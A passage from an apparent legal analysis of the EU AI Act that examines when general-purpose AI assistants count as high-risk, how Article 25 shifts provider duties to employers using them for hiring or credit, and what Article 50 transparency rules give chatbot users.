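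appliedAI Institute for Europe itself concluded that a use of AI may not always have a single intended purpose, as the Act assumes. Small details of a product can also change its tier. Software for planning shifts might be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it takes employees' personal characteristics into account. The institute asked for guidance on how to interpret intended purpose for systems with many uses.

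## Is a general-purpose assistant high-risk by default?

A general-purpose assistant is often high-risk by default, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a provider that presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything must treat it as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out the uses listed in Annex III. The draft isn't binding and the Act doesn't state this rule explicitly, so the Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

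The dispute is about systems that can do an Annex III task but weren't built for it. A company that makes a CV sorter intends it for hiring, whereas the furniture retailer's assistant can compare texts of any kind, including job applications. Both products can give a manager the same ranked list of forty people, but it is much less obvious that the assistant's provider intended this use.

### Who decides what an assistant is for?

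Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the question unsettled. A provider might avoid high-risk status just by describing its system's purpose in terms that fall outside Annex III, or authorities might be able to look past the description to how people use the system. On this point the paper cites a 2025 article on general-purpose applications by Rolf Schwartmann, a German law professor, and Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament.

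Software companies generally want an assistant's classification to depend on how its provider describes it. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response from the business software trade association BSA, argues that an assistant is not high-risk if its provider presents it as a general tool not designed for specific high-risk uses. It also argues that limits in contracts and acceptable use policies should count, and that a customer who chooses a high-risk use anyway should be responsible for it. This reading stays close to the Act's definition, under which the provider's intention determines a system's purpose. It also resembles Brain Products, where the manufacturer's stated purpose kept a device outside medical device law. But it would allow a provider to earn money from recruiters while disclaiming recruitment in one sentence of its terms of service.

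If authorities could instead rely on actual or foreseeable use, that sentence would have no effect. Job applicants would be better protected, since a bad ranking from a general assistant harms them just as much. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the possibility of relying on use without arguing for it. They worry that otherwise agents with large effects on people could escape the Act's main duties. But providers must classify a system before anyone uses it, and the Act treats predictable but unintended uses separately, as foreseeable misuse.

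DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that someone who uses a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". If that use is high-risk, the user may take on a provider's duties. This reading of intended purpose is hard to defend because Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider". The European Commission also states in its draft guidelines that "intended to be used", the phrase in nearly all Annex III entries, means the purpose as the provider defines it.

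BSA reaches almost the same conclusion with a better argument. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider's intention therefore still determines the system's initial classification, and the customer's choice matters only afterwards. Under either argument, if a manager at the furniture retailer uses the assistant to rank applicants, the provider's duties could fall on the retailer, which knows nothing about how the model was trained.

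### Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the draft

The Commission answers this question in four paragraphs. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 11 asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended uses unambiguously. If they intend the system for many contexts, they should describe those too.

Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have several purposes, including general-purpose ones. An authority that followed it would proceed roughly like this:

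1. Collect what the provider has written about the system: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation.
2. Check whether these present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
3. If so, check whether they consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. If they do not, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.
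4. If there is an exclusion, check whether the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation provide for or promote the excluded uses. If they do, the exclusion fails.

The provider must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all the materials. Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. An unsure provider can ask these authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk.

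The list of documents includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) doesn't mention. Including them seems reasonable, because an assistant's provider usually relies on a usage policy to tell customers what they may and may not do. A policy that forbids screening job applicants helps to show that hiring is not an intended use, while one that sets conditions for screening them suggests that it is.

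Two published readings of paragraph 12 are stricter than its text. In September 2026, BSA followed up its response with *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach*, which claims that the paragraph makes a system high-risk wherever high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider prevents every one of them. Gardhouse and colleagues read it as making a disclaimer ineffective where the provider's materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. But the paragraph mentions foreseeability only for systems without consistent limits, and a disclaimer fails because the provider promotes the use, not because customers will predictably try it. A provider that excludes hiring everywhere and never advertises it could therefore keep its assistant out of the high-risk tier, even if everyone expects some managers to rank applicants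 with it.

It is less clear whether the assistant must also refuse to rank them. Paragraph 12 only requires providers to describe their limits, so BSA is wrong that they would have to prevent every high-risk use. However, law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that contractual exclusions "without coherent operational substance" will not protect providers of general-purpose systems and workplace copilots. If an assistant immediately ranks forty people despite a policy against it, the exclusion arguably has little substance. The final guidelines should settle this, because providers can rewrite a policy quickly, whereas reliable refusals take engineering work and would block some harmless requests.

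### The test applied to an assistant

Suppose the provider of the furniture retailer's assistant sells it to businesses as "an assistant for every team and every task". The table applies paragraph 12 to four invented versions of the provider's policy and marketing. The results are inferences from the draft, which gives no worked example for paragraph 12.

| Usage policy | Business marketing | Likely result |
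|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention hiring or other Annex III uses | The slogan, with examples from writing and research | High-risk, because nothing limits the broad presentation |
| Forbids all Annex III uses | The slogan, plus a customer story about a recruiter's shortlist | High-risk, because the story promotes a forbidden use |
| Allows hiring and other Annex III uses if a person reviews the result | The slogan, with examples from writing and research | High-risk, because the policy permits the uses on a condition |
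| Forbids all Annex III uses, naming each one | Examples from writing and research only, with the same limits in the manual and sales pages | Probably not high-risk |

The second version may be common. DLA Piper reports that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in areas such as human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decision making. Not all of this advertising describes an Annex III use. A page that suggests using an assistant to write job advertisements or plan staff training promotes HR work, but not the selection or evaluation of people. It is much harder to argue that a customer story about shortlisting applicants falls outside Annex III.

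The third version, which requires human review, may be better for applicants than saying nothing. But the Commission states in the draft that human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls under Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A provider that requires human review has met part of one high-risk duty and must still meet the others.

To reach the fourth version, the provider would have to exclude more than recruitment, because Annex III also covers marking students' work, credit scoring and helping judges to research the law. "Not for high-risk uses" would probably not be concrete enough, since few customers could name those uses. The provider would also need to drop or qualify its slogan, because "every task" contradicts any list of exceptions. It could perhaps sell a separate recruitment product that met the high-risk requirements and exclude recruitment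 from the general assistant's permitted uses.

Paragraph 12 would therefore stop providers from advertising a use and excluding it in the small print. It would do less about a careful provider that excludes hiring in its documents but leaves the software unchanged. The retailer's manager would still get the same list, and only the party legally responsible for it would change.

### Does the Act support paragraph 12?

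The definition of intended purpose supports the Commission's position when a provider advertises a listed use, because sales materials count as evidence of that purpose. Brain Products did not settle which prevails when a label and a sales campaign contradict each other, but it would be odd for the label to prevail when the definition mentions both.

The case is harder when a provider's documents don't mention a high-risk use such as hiring. One argument for the Commission's position is that a provider that sells an assistant for "every task" has described a purpose that includes hiring. However, Article 3(12) refers to "the specific context and conditions of use", and a slogan specifies neither. On that view, a provider that has never mentioned hiring has not given its system that purpose, and the Commission is relying on an assumption about what customers will do. The Council's 2022 draft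 of the Act had an explicit rule on excluding high-risk uses from general-purpose systems, but the final Act has no equivalent classification rule.

Recital 85 states that general-purpose AI systems "may be used as high-risk AI systems by themselves" or become components of other high-risk systems. It adds that their providers should cooperate with the providers of the high-risk systems concerned. The first point is consistent with the idea that an unmodified assistant can be high-risk, but the second implies that the provider responsible for a high-risk use will often be another company.

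Article 75(2), as adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities have good reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. The wording refers to what people can do with a system, which slightly supports the Commission's position. But the article only sets out how authorities investigate. It doesn't make every such system high-risk, and the suspected breach might concern a requirement that isn't specific to high-risk systems, such as the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine.

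Article 25 offers critics a better argument. It refers to someone changing the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that has not been classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk tier. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the amended article also requires the original provider to help whoever makes such a change, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system should not be adapted into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion therefore has legal effect here even if it doesn't appear in every brochure. However, that rule concerns cooperation rather than classification, and paragraph 12 also leaves general-purpose systems with consistent limits outside the tier.

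The Act supports the rule against contradictory marketing well but the rule about silence only moderately, so a court could keep the first and reject the second. Until a court rules, national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, as *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, points out. A provider that departs from that reading would need to document good reasons.

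### Minor tasks and profiling

A provider whose assistant has an Annex III purpose might still hope for the exemption under Article 6(3), but the Commission wants providers to read its four conditions narrowly. There is no further assessment in which a provider could argue that its system is harmless for some other reason. The draft includes these examples:

| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
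|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to an assessor |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Replacing someone's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's marking | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
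| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

In all the examples in the middle column, the system doesn't materially influence the decision. An official who receives a list of legal provisions still has to work out whether the applicant qualifies, while an official who receives a recommendation may just accept it.

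Much of what the furniture retailer's staff do with the assistant would fit these conditions. They might ask it to put forty CVs into the same format, schedule interviews, or correct the grammar in a manager's finished notes. However, the exemption depends on the tasks the provider intends the system to do, not on individual requests, and a provider that sells an assistant for every task does not intend it for a narrow one. To use the exemption, the provider would presumably have to limit the assistant's role in hiring to tasks such as formatting and scheduling, state that limit consistently across its documents, and do the same for the other areas in Annex III.

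The Commission accepts that a person's role can help to show, for example, that a task is preparatory, but a provider still cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This makes sense for a ranking, because if the manager who makes the final decision reads only the top ten applications, the assistant's ranking has already excluded the other thirty applicants.

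A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and the retailer's ranking would count as profiling even if the assistant's provider called it a preparatory step. CVs contain personal data, and ranking applicants by suitability evaluates their ability to do a job, which the Commission gives as an example of what profiling can predict.

According to the draft, simply classifying people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. Similarly, a table of which applicants have a forklift licence might not be profiling, but a column headed "likely to be reliable" would be. This difference is easy to control in a dedicated product with fixed functions. Users of a chat assistant write their own requests, so they can ask for the table in one message and the judgement in the next.

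The exemption is therefore much more useful to makers of narrow tools than to providers of general assistants. Neither group can use it to split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses linked components together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

### Responses to the consultation

The Commission consulted on the draft from 19 May to 23 July 2026. When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk tier. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, also concluded from the draft's more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules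 broadly.

BSA made the most far-reaching objection. In July it argued that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category", and in September that the draft turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. Both claims go too far. A high-risk assistant is still a general-purpose system under the Act's definition, and an equally capable assistant with consistent limits would stay outside the high-risk tier. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, but this would change little, because the previous sentence already makes broadly marketed systems without limits high-risk. BSA's request for examples of sufficient limits is more useful. It is also right that providers may not be able to see or control what customers do, but they do control their own marketing, which is the main subject of paragraph 12.

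A more serious problem, raised in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), is that paragraph 12 blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. This is a fair criticism of the rule for uses the provider doesn't mention. If a provider doesn't mention hiring, the fact that managers will predictably use the assistant for it helps make hiring an intended purpose, even though paragraph 10 puts predictable but unintended uses in a separate category. DIHK asks for sample wording, a checklist and a self-assessment template.

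DIHK also wants authorities to penalise companies only for deliberate misrepresentation, not for an honestly documented classification that the authorities later reject. That would be fair to small firms while the law is unclear. If the rule were permanent, though, every provider would have a reason to choose the most convenient interpretation, document it and wait for an authority to disagree.

ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from an association of small technology companies, makes a narrower request. It takes paragraph 12 as given and asks the Commission to confirm that a product with a narrow purpose doesn't become high-risk because of the model it uses. The draft already suggests this, since the rule concerns how a provider presents the system. A proofreading tool built on a large language model can have a narrow purpose even if the model could also assess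 loan applications.

The sharpest disagreement is about human review. ACT wants human involvement to count towards a lower classification if it is genuine and can change the outcome. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation, argues that some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk tier. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It also wants no exemption for any system that materially influences decisions, even if the system appears to meet one of the four conditions.

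The civil society position fits the Act better on this point. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be circular to let a system avoid that category because oversight is promised. ACT's proposal would also be hard to check before sale, because whether a manager really reconsiders a ranking depends on her workload and habits rather than on the software.

The same organisation notes that a general-purpose AI system can become high-risk in use even if its original provider didn't intend it, and asks the Commission to specify when a deployer takes over the provider's responsibilities. BSA and ACT also want this clarified, though for different reasons. Among researchers, Gardhouse and colleagues welcomed the "much-needed clarity" in the draft's treatment of general-purpose systems.

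The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have done so as of early December, and paragraph 12 has not changed since May.

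## Who carries the high-risk duties when a general-purpose system is used for hiring or credit?

The duties mostly fall on whoever gives the system its high-risk purpose. A company that provides a general assistant and advertises it for hiring carries them. If the company consistently rules out hiring but an employer uses the assistant for it anyway, the duties pass to the employer, and the company probably doesn't have to help.

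Article 25(1) can transfer a provider's obligations to importers, distributors, deployers and other third parties. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, this happens when they put their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modify one that then remains high-risk. Point (c), which matters most for assistants, covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

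### Does using an assistant change its purpose?

It isn't obvious how a customer could change a system's purpose under point (c), since that purpose depends on what the provider intends. Using the system to rank applicants might be foreseeable misuse rather than a change of purpose.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, thinks a company that deploys a general-purpose system in a high-risk area probably changes the system's purpose. On a narrower reading, the purpose would change only if the company did more, such as building a recruitment tool on top of the system. Under that reading, an employer could rank applicants with an assistant whose provider had excluded hiring, and the system would not be high-risk for anyone. Nobody would have to test the rankings, and the employer would not even have a deployer's duty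 to assign competent people to oversee the system.

The broadest reading goes too far the other way, because a single prompt could change the system's purpose. A manager who typed "rank these forty applicants" would make her employer a provider, which should have assessed the system before she sent the prompt. A workable middle position is that the purpose changes when a company adopts ranking as a regular use, for example by writing it into its recruitment procedure. The definition of "putting into service" supports this to some extent, because it includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company can be the provider of a system that nobody else uses. However, the Act doesn't explicitly make regular use the threshold.

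### The hiring example, three ways

Suppose the furniture retailer has 200 employees and its management has told managers to use the assistant to rank applicants for every vacancy. From 2 December 2027, somebody will have to do the provider's four main tasks before such a system goes into use. These are risk management (for example, checking whether the assistant marks down people with career gaps), technical documentation, registration, and the conformity assessment, in which the provider itself checks that the system meets the requirements.

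Who must do this depends on what the AI company has written about hiring. The table follows the Commission's draft on classification.

| What the AI company did | Who must do the four tasks | What that party knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded hiring in all its materials | The retailer | The jobs, the applicants and how managers use the rankings | Training data, design choices, past test results, warning of updates |
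| Sold the assistant "for every task" without excluding hiring | The AI company | The system's design and testing | The retailer's jobs, applicants and habits |
| Excluded hiring in its terms but advertised it | The AI company | The system's design and testing | The retailer's jobs, applicants and habits |

If the AI company excluded hiring, the retailer could still run some useful tests, such as changing only the names or ages on forty old applications and checking whether the ranking shifts. But it could not find out what data the model was trained on, so it could hardly show that the data were suitable and representative. Its test results could also become outdated if the AI company updated the model. The update could count as a substantial modification, but the AI company has little reason to warn a customer who isn't supposed to be using the assistant for hiring.

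A firm of this size usually counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation. They may also scale their quality management to their size, as long as they keep the rigour that compliance requires. The retailer would have less paperwork, but it would still have to document a model it has never seen. Its realistic options are to stop ranking applicants with the assistant or to buy a recruitment product whose provider has done the compliance work.

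If the AI company sold the assistant for every task and never excluded hiring, the retailer is only a deployer and has lighter duties. The AI company then has to assess the assistant for hiring without knowing whether its customers recruit warehouse staff or surgeons, so its instructions would need to state which kinds of ranking it has tested.

This result depends on the Commission's contested view that a broadly marketed assistant is high-risk if its provider says nothing about high-risk uses. If the Court of Justice rejected that view, the assistant would start outside the high-risk tier and the retailer would become the provider after all. But the AI company would have to help the retailer, because it had not told customers not to turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The retailer would therefore be better off than if the AI company had excluded hiring.

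If the AI company excluded hiring in its terms but advertised the assistant for it, the exclusion fails under the draft and the company has all four tasks. This may not help the retailer much, because an AI company that relies on its terms will probably not have assessed or registered the assistant for hiring. The retailer would then be using a high-risk system with no CE mark and no instructions for ranking applicants. If the two companies disagreed about responsibility, a saved copy of the advert promoting the assistant for recruitment would be among the retailer's best evidence.

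### When the AI company has to help

Under Article 25(2), when someone else becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but remains responsible for what it sells to everyone else. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other assistance needed for compliance.

The 2024 version put this duty in general terms. The Omnibus added three things that it includes where relevant:

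- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the requirements
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For the retailer, this could mean learning that the assistant tends to favour whichever CV comes first in a long list, and getting a stable version to test, both of which it lacks in the first row of the table. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

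An AI company can therefore keep its assistant out of the high-risk tier with one sentence in its usage policy, such as "customers may not use this service for any purpose listed in Annex III", if its other materials are consistent with that sentence. An employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway then becomes the provider. The same sentence also releases the AI company from having to help that employer.

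Together, the exception and the draft's rule on broad marketing could mean that the Omnibus's new list rarely applies to general assistants. An AI company that sells its assistant for everything and excludes nothing is already the provider of a high-risk system, so no transfer takes place. If it excludes high-risk uses clearly enough to avoid that status, it has probably also ended its duty to help. A transfer with help is still possible if the company limits its assistant to, say, writing and research without expressly forbidding customers to adapt it for high-risk uses, but a well-advised company would add that ban. The list should be more useful for narrower products, such as a contract search tool that an employer starts using to search CVs.

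One defence of the exception is that, without it, an AI company that doesn't want its assistant used for hiring would have to write documentation and arrange testing for customers who had broken its terms. Those customers also have a good reason to choose a product built for recruitment if the AI company doesn't help them. This argument is convincing when the company tries to stop the forbidden use, but much weaker when it keeps collecting subscription fees from employers it knows are using the assistant to rank applicants.

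The exception is also badly drafted. It says "This paragraph shall not apply", but that paragraph includes the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, an AI company that excluded high-risk uses would remain a provider of the retailer's system, while one that said nothing would not. The legislators can hardly have meant to penalize a company for excluding those uses. The rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, so a court would probably limit the exception to those duties.

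### Written agreements with suppliers

The retailer might have another way to get the information. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Tools and components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose models released under such a licence are not.

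If the retailer has become the provider of a hiring system, the AI company supplies the main part of it. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. The retailer could therefore argue that the AI company owes it an agreement under paragraph 4, even though the company owes it no help under paragraph 2.

Schnurr wants regulators to interpret the duty more narrowly. Suppliers would owe an agreement only if they had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and a clear exclusion in their terms would be evidence that they had no such contract. A supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses, or knew about the use and accepted it, could not rely on the exclusion. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and the proposal would suit large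 suppliers. A good legal argument for the proposal is that it would stop paragraph 4 from making the exception in paragraph 2 pointless. But the Act's text doesn't require a contract "concerning that system", so the retailer would have a reasonable case.

Winning that case might not achieve much. A firm with 200 employees has little power to negotiate with a global AI company, which could respond by closing the firm's account. Even a willing supplier could refuse some requests, because the duty covers only what the provider needs for compliance and, under recital 88, should not compromise trade secrets. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would at least save small firms from writing their own.

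Schnurr also suggests sharing information according to its sensitivity. Suppliers could publish general descriptions, disclose test results under confidentiality agreements, and let a trusted third party verify the most sensitive material. Third-party verification could suit small employers, because an independent tester could test once how an assistant ranks applicants, and hundreds of firms could rely on the result. Each firm would still have to check that the tests resembled its own vacancies.

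### Credit

The same rules apply to credit. Suppose the retailer lets customers pay for sofas in instalments, and its staff ask the assistant which customers are likely to keep up the payments. According to DLA Piper, the Commission's draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or meet credit obligations. Under that definition, the staff are asking about creditworthiness even if the assistant never produces a numerical score.

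It is less clear whether a sofa loan counts as an essential private service, the heading under which Annex III lists credit scoring. The Commission's draft includes bank accounts, mortgages, and loans and credit generally, but excludes premium credit cards and special loans for purposes such as leisure. The same instalment plan might pay for a family's only beds or a couple's second sofa. The retailer couldn't avoid the question by calling the check fraud detection, because that exception covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud.

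If the use is high-risk, Article 25 allocates the provider's duties as it does for hiring. Companies that deploy AI for credit scoring must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Private employers generally don't have to do this for hiring tools. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. If the AI company had excluded credit scoring, the retailer would have to complete the assessment as deployer and also carry out all the provider's duties.

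### Employees, resellers and private users

The example so far assumes that the retailer's management approved the rankings. If company policy forbids them and a manager pastes forty CVs into the assistant anyway, the retailer could argue that it isn't the deployer. The definition, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires a deployer to use the system "under its authority", and the retailer had forbidden this use. If so, the manager would be the deployer, since choosing warehouse staff isn't a personal activity. She might also become the provider and have to carry out a conformity assessment, which the legislators probably didn't intend for a shop manager.

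It makes more sense to treat the retailer as the deployer, because the manager was choosing staff on its behalf and her ranking affected whom it interviewed. It is less clear that the retailer also becomes the provider, because one employee's forbidden request doesn't look like a company's decision to give the assistant a new purpose. If the AI company had also excluded hiring, nobody might have a provider's duties towards those forty applicants.

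The answer should change if management finds out and lets the manager continue. The Act has no specific rule on this, but a company ban that nobody enforces should carry about as much weight as an AI company's exclusion that its own adverts contradict. An authority could reasonably ask whether the retailer had trained its managers, checked how they used the assistant, and given them another way to get through forty applications. If the manager used a personal account, the retailer would have a stronger claim that it didn't know, but the ban would also be harder to enforce.

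The division of duties is clearer when another company builds a hiring tool on the assistant and sells it under its own name. That company is a provider under the ordinary definition, so Article 25(1)(c) isn't needed, and the retailer is a deployer. This is probably the best arrangement for applicants, because a recruitment software company can learn about hiring, test its product properly and spread the cost over many customers.

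The recruitment company still depends on information from its suppliers. The assistant's provider may use another company's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models in Copilot. The recruitment company would then have a contract with the assistant's provider but perhaps none with the model's developer. Article 25(4) appears to require an agreement with each supplier. Schnurr argues that each company should instead get the information it needs from its direct supplier. This is more practical, especially for tools that use outside services such as search engines while running, since the operators of those services may not know that they are part of a hiring system. The weakness, which Schnurr acknowledges, is that Article 25(4) leaves largely undefined what suppliers further up the chain owe one another.

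An employer can also become a provider by building a tool for its own use. The law firm Freshfields discusses an employer that gives a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini its internal policies and instructions to create an assistant that answers staff questions. An employer that puts such an assistant into service under its own name fits the definition of a provider. The consequences are small because answering questions about holiday rules isn't a high-risk use. They would be much larger if the HR department later added instructions for scoring applicants.

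A parent who asks an AI assistant to rank applicants for a nanny job is presumably not a deployer, because the use is personal. Article 25(1) also mentions "other third parties", but calling her a provider would be a stretch, since she isn't marketing a system or putting one into service under her own name. If the AI company excluded hiring, nobody has high-risk duties towards the applicants. If it didn't, it still has its own duties, because they depend on the purpose it gave the assistant rather than on who uses it. A self-employed plumber who uses the assistant to rank apprenticeship applicants is not exempt, because he is hiring for his business.

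### Who should have the duties?

One argument for giving the employer the duties is that it knows what the ranking is for. The retailer knows that a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, that most applicants have never written a CV before, and that its managers read only the top ten. The AI company knows none of this unless someone tells it. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that companies further down the chain better understand the context in which people use a system, and add that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only after others build it into a product. The employer also chose to use the assistant for hiring and can stop at any time.

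Schnurr worries that heavy duties on suppliers would turn the high-risk rules into general requirements for software used mostly for other purposes. Suppliers might respond by refusing to serve high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

The argument for giving the high-risk duties to the AI company is that it has technical control: it chose the training method, can run large tests and can correct a fault for every customer at once. If a thousand employers each had to investigate whether the same assistant disadvantages older applicants, they would repeat the same work, and most would do it badly. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are more reliably fixed in the model than in each product built on it. They also cite how software companies in the US have shifted risk management onto their customers,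 which can undermine safety when those customers lack practical control.

The AI company also has more bargaining power than a small employer. It writes the terms, and the employer can only accept them or go elsewhere. If a rule lets the company assign the high-risk duties to the employer in a standard contract, the company will tend to do so when that reduces its own burden, even though the employer may be unable to carry them out.

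Neither the AI company nor the employer could meet all the high-risk duties alone, and the ordinary rules already divide them between provider and deployer. That division works when the AI company accepts hiring as a purpose. If its exclusion of hiring is effective, however, the employer takes on both roles and may have no right to the information it needs to meet the provider's duties. The argument about context supports making the employer responsible for how it uses a ranking, but gives little support for making it document a model that another company trained.

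### The Commission's guidelines on Article 25

The Commission has planned guidance on these questions for over a year. *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the AI Office would separate its guidance on classification from its guidance on how the duties apply to different companies. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

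CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described them as still in development in June. The Commission appears not to have published even a draft by early December 2026. This delay is less visible than the delay to the classification guidelines, but it matters as much to employers, who need to know whether they are deployers or providers before they can prepare for December 2027.

The European Commission promises "more detailed explanations" of when the three situations in Article 25(1) may arise, in a footnote to the classification draft. These should help settle whether using an unmodified assistant to rank applicants changes the assistant's purpose. The footnote doesn't cover what counts as having "clearly specified" an exclusion under Article 25(2), or whether a supplier that has done so must still sign an agreement under Article 25(4).

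## What protects chatbot users when only transparency rules apply?

The AI Act guarantees these users little more than being told that they are talking to a machine. Several other EU laws fill some of the gaps, but most apply only to very large services or help only after something has gone wrong.

Suppose one of the furniture retailer's managers also has the assistant on her own phone. Her marriage has just ended, and most nights she talks to it for two hours. One night she asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressants. Keeping someone company and giving a private person medical advice are not Annex III uses, so the assistant's provider can allow both and stay out of the high-risk tier. If the provider has excluded the uses that Annex III lists, its main duties towards her under the Act's rules for systems come from Article 50.

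### Disclosure and marking

Article 50(1) requires the provider to disclose, by the start of the first interaction, that the assistant is AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the product an "assistant" is enough.

The Commission limits the exception for obvious interactions to cases that leave almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI. A provider also can't rely on this exception if vulnerable members of the public can use the system, so even a famous chatbot needs a notice telling users that it is an AI.

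| Situation | What the guidelines expect |
|---|---|
| Trained office staff use an internal assistant | No notice, because they know it is AI |
| A customer opens the chat window on the retailer's website | A clear notice at the start of the session |
| Someone talks to a companion app, or asks a chatbot for health, legal or financial advice | A notice, and probably reminders during the conversation |
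| A user asks whether she is talking to a person, or seems confused about it | Disclosure at that point, whatever notices came before |
| An AI agent emails a stranger to make a booking | Disclosure that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting |

The manager should therefore get reminders as well as a first notice, since she is distressed and is asking about her health.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated content, for example with watermarks or metadata, and to provide a way to detect the marks. A summary of a document needs a mark, but a translation or a spelling correction doesn't. The duty mostly protects people who come across the content later. If the manager posted the assistant's answer in a forum, other members could in principle check that a machine wrote it, but they would still have to find out for themselves whether the advice was safe.

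National authorities enforce these duties, or the AI Office does where one company provides both the model and the system. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the model rules, with a lower limit for small firms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, but if the notices and marks are in place, dangerous advice from the assistant does not violate Article 50.

### What Article 50 leaves out

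Article 50 doesn't require the provider to test how the assistant answers questions about medication, check users' ages, or tell anyone if a user is harmed. The Commission wants child-friendly notices wherever children may use a system, but a provider can write those without knowing which of its users are children.

The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage foreseeable risks to health and report serious incidents. The company behind the assistant may have separate duties if its model carries systemic risk. Those duties cover harmful manipulation, among other risks, but they concern large-scale effects and would rarely depend on one user's conversations.

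According to the guidelines, disclosure is meant to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI. It should work fairly well against deception, such as a sales bot that pretends to be a person. It protects much less against emotional dependence, because people can become attached to something they know is a machine, and the manager has always known she is talking to one.

Companion chatbots designed to infer people's emotions from biometric data face stricter rules, for reasons that have little to do with dependence. The Act treats such systems as high-risk, unless it bans them. A companion designed to detect sadness in a user's voice would therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in her typed messages would not, even if the messages reveal far more about her state of mind.

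### Evidence of harm

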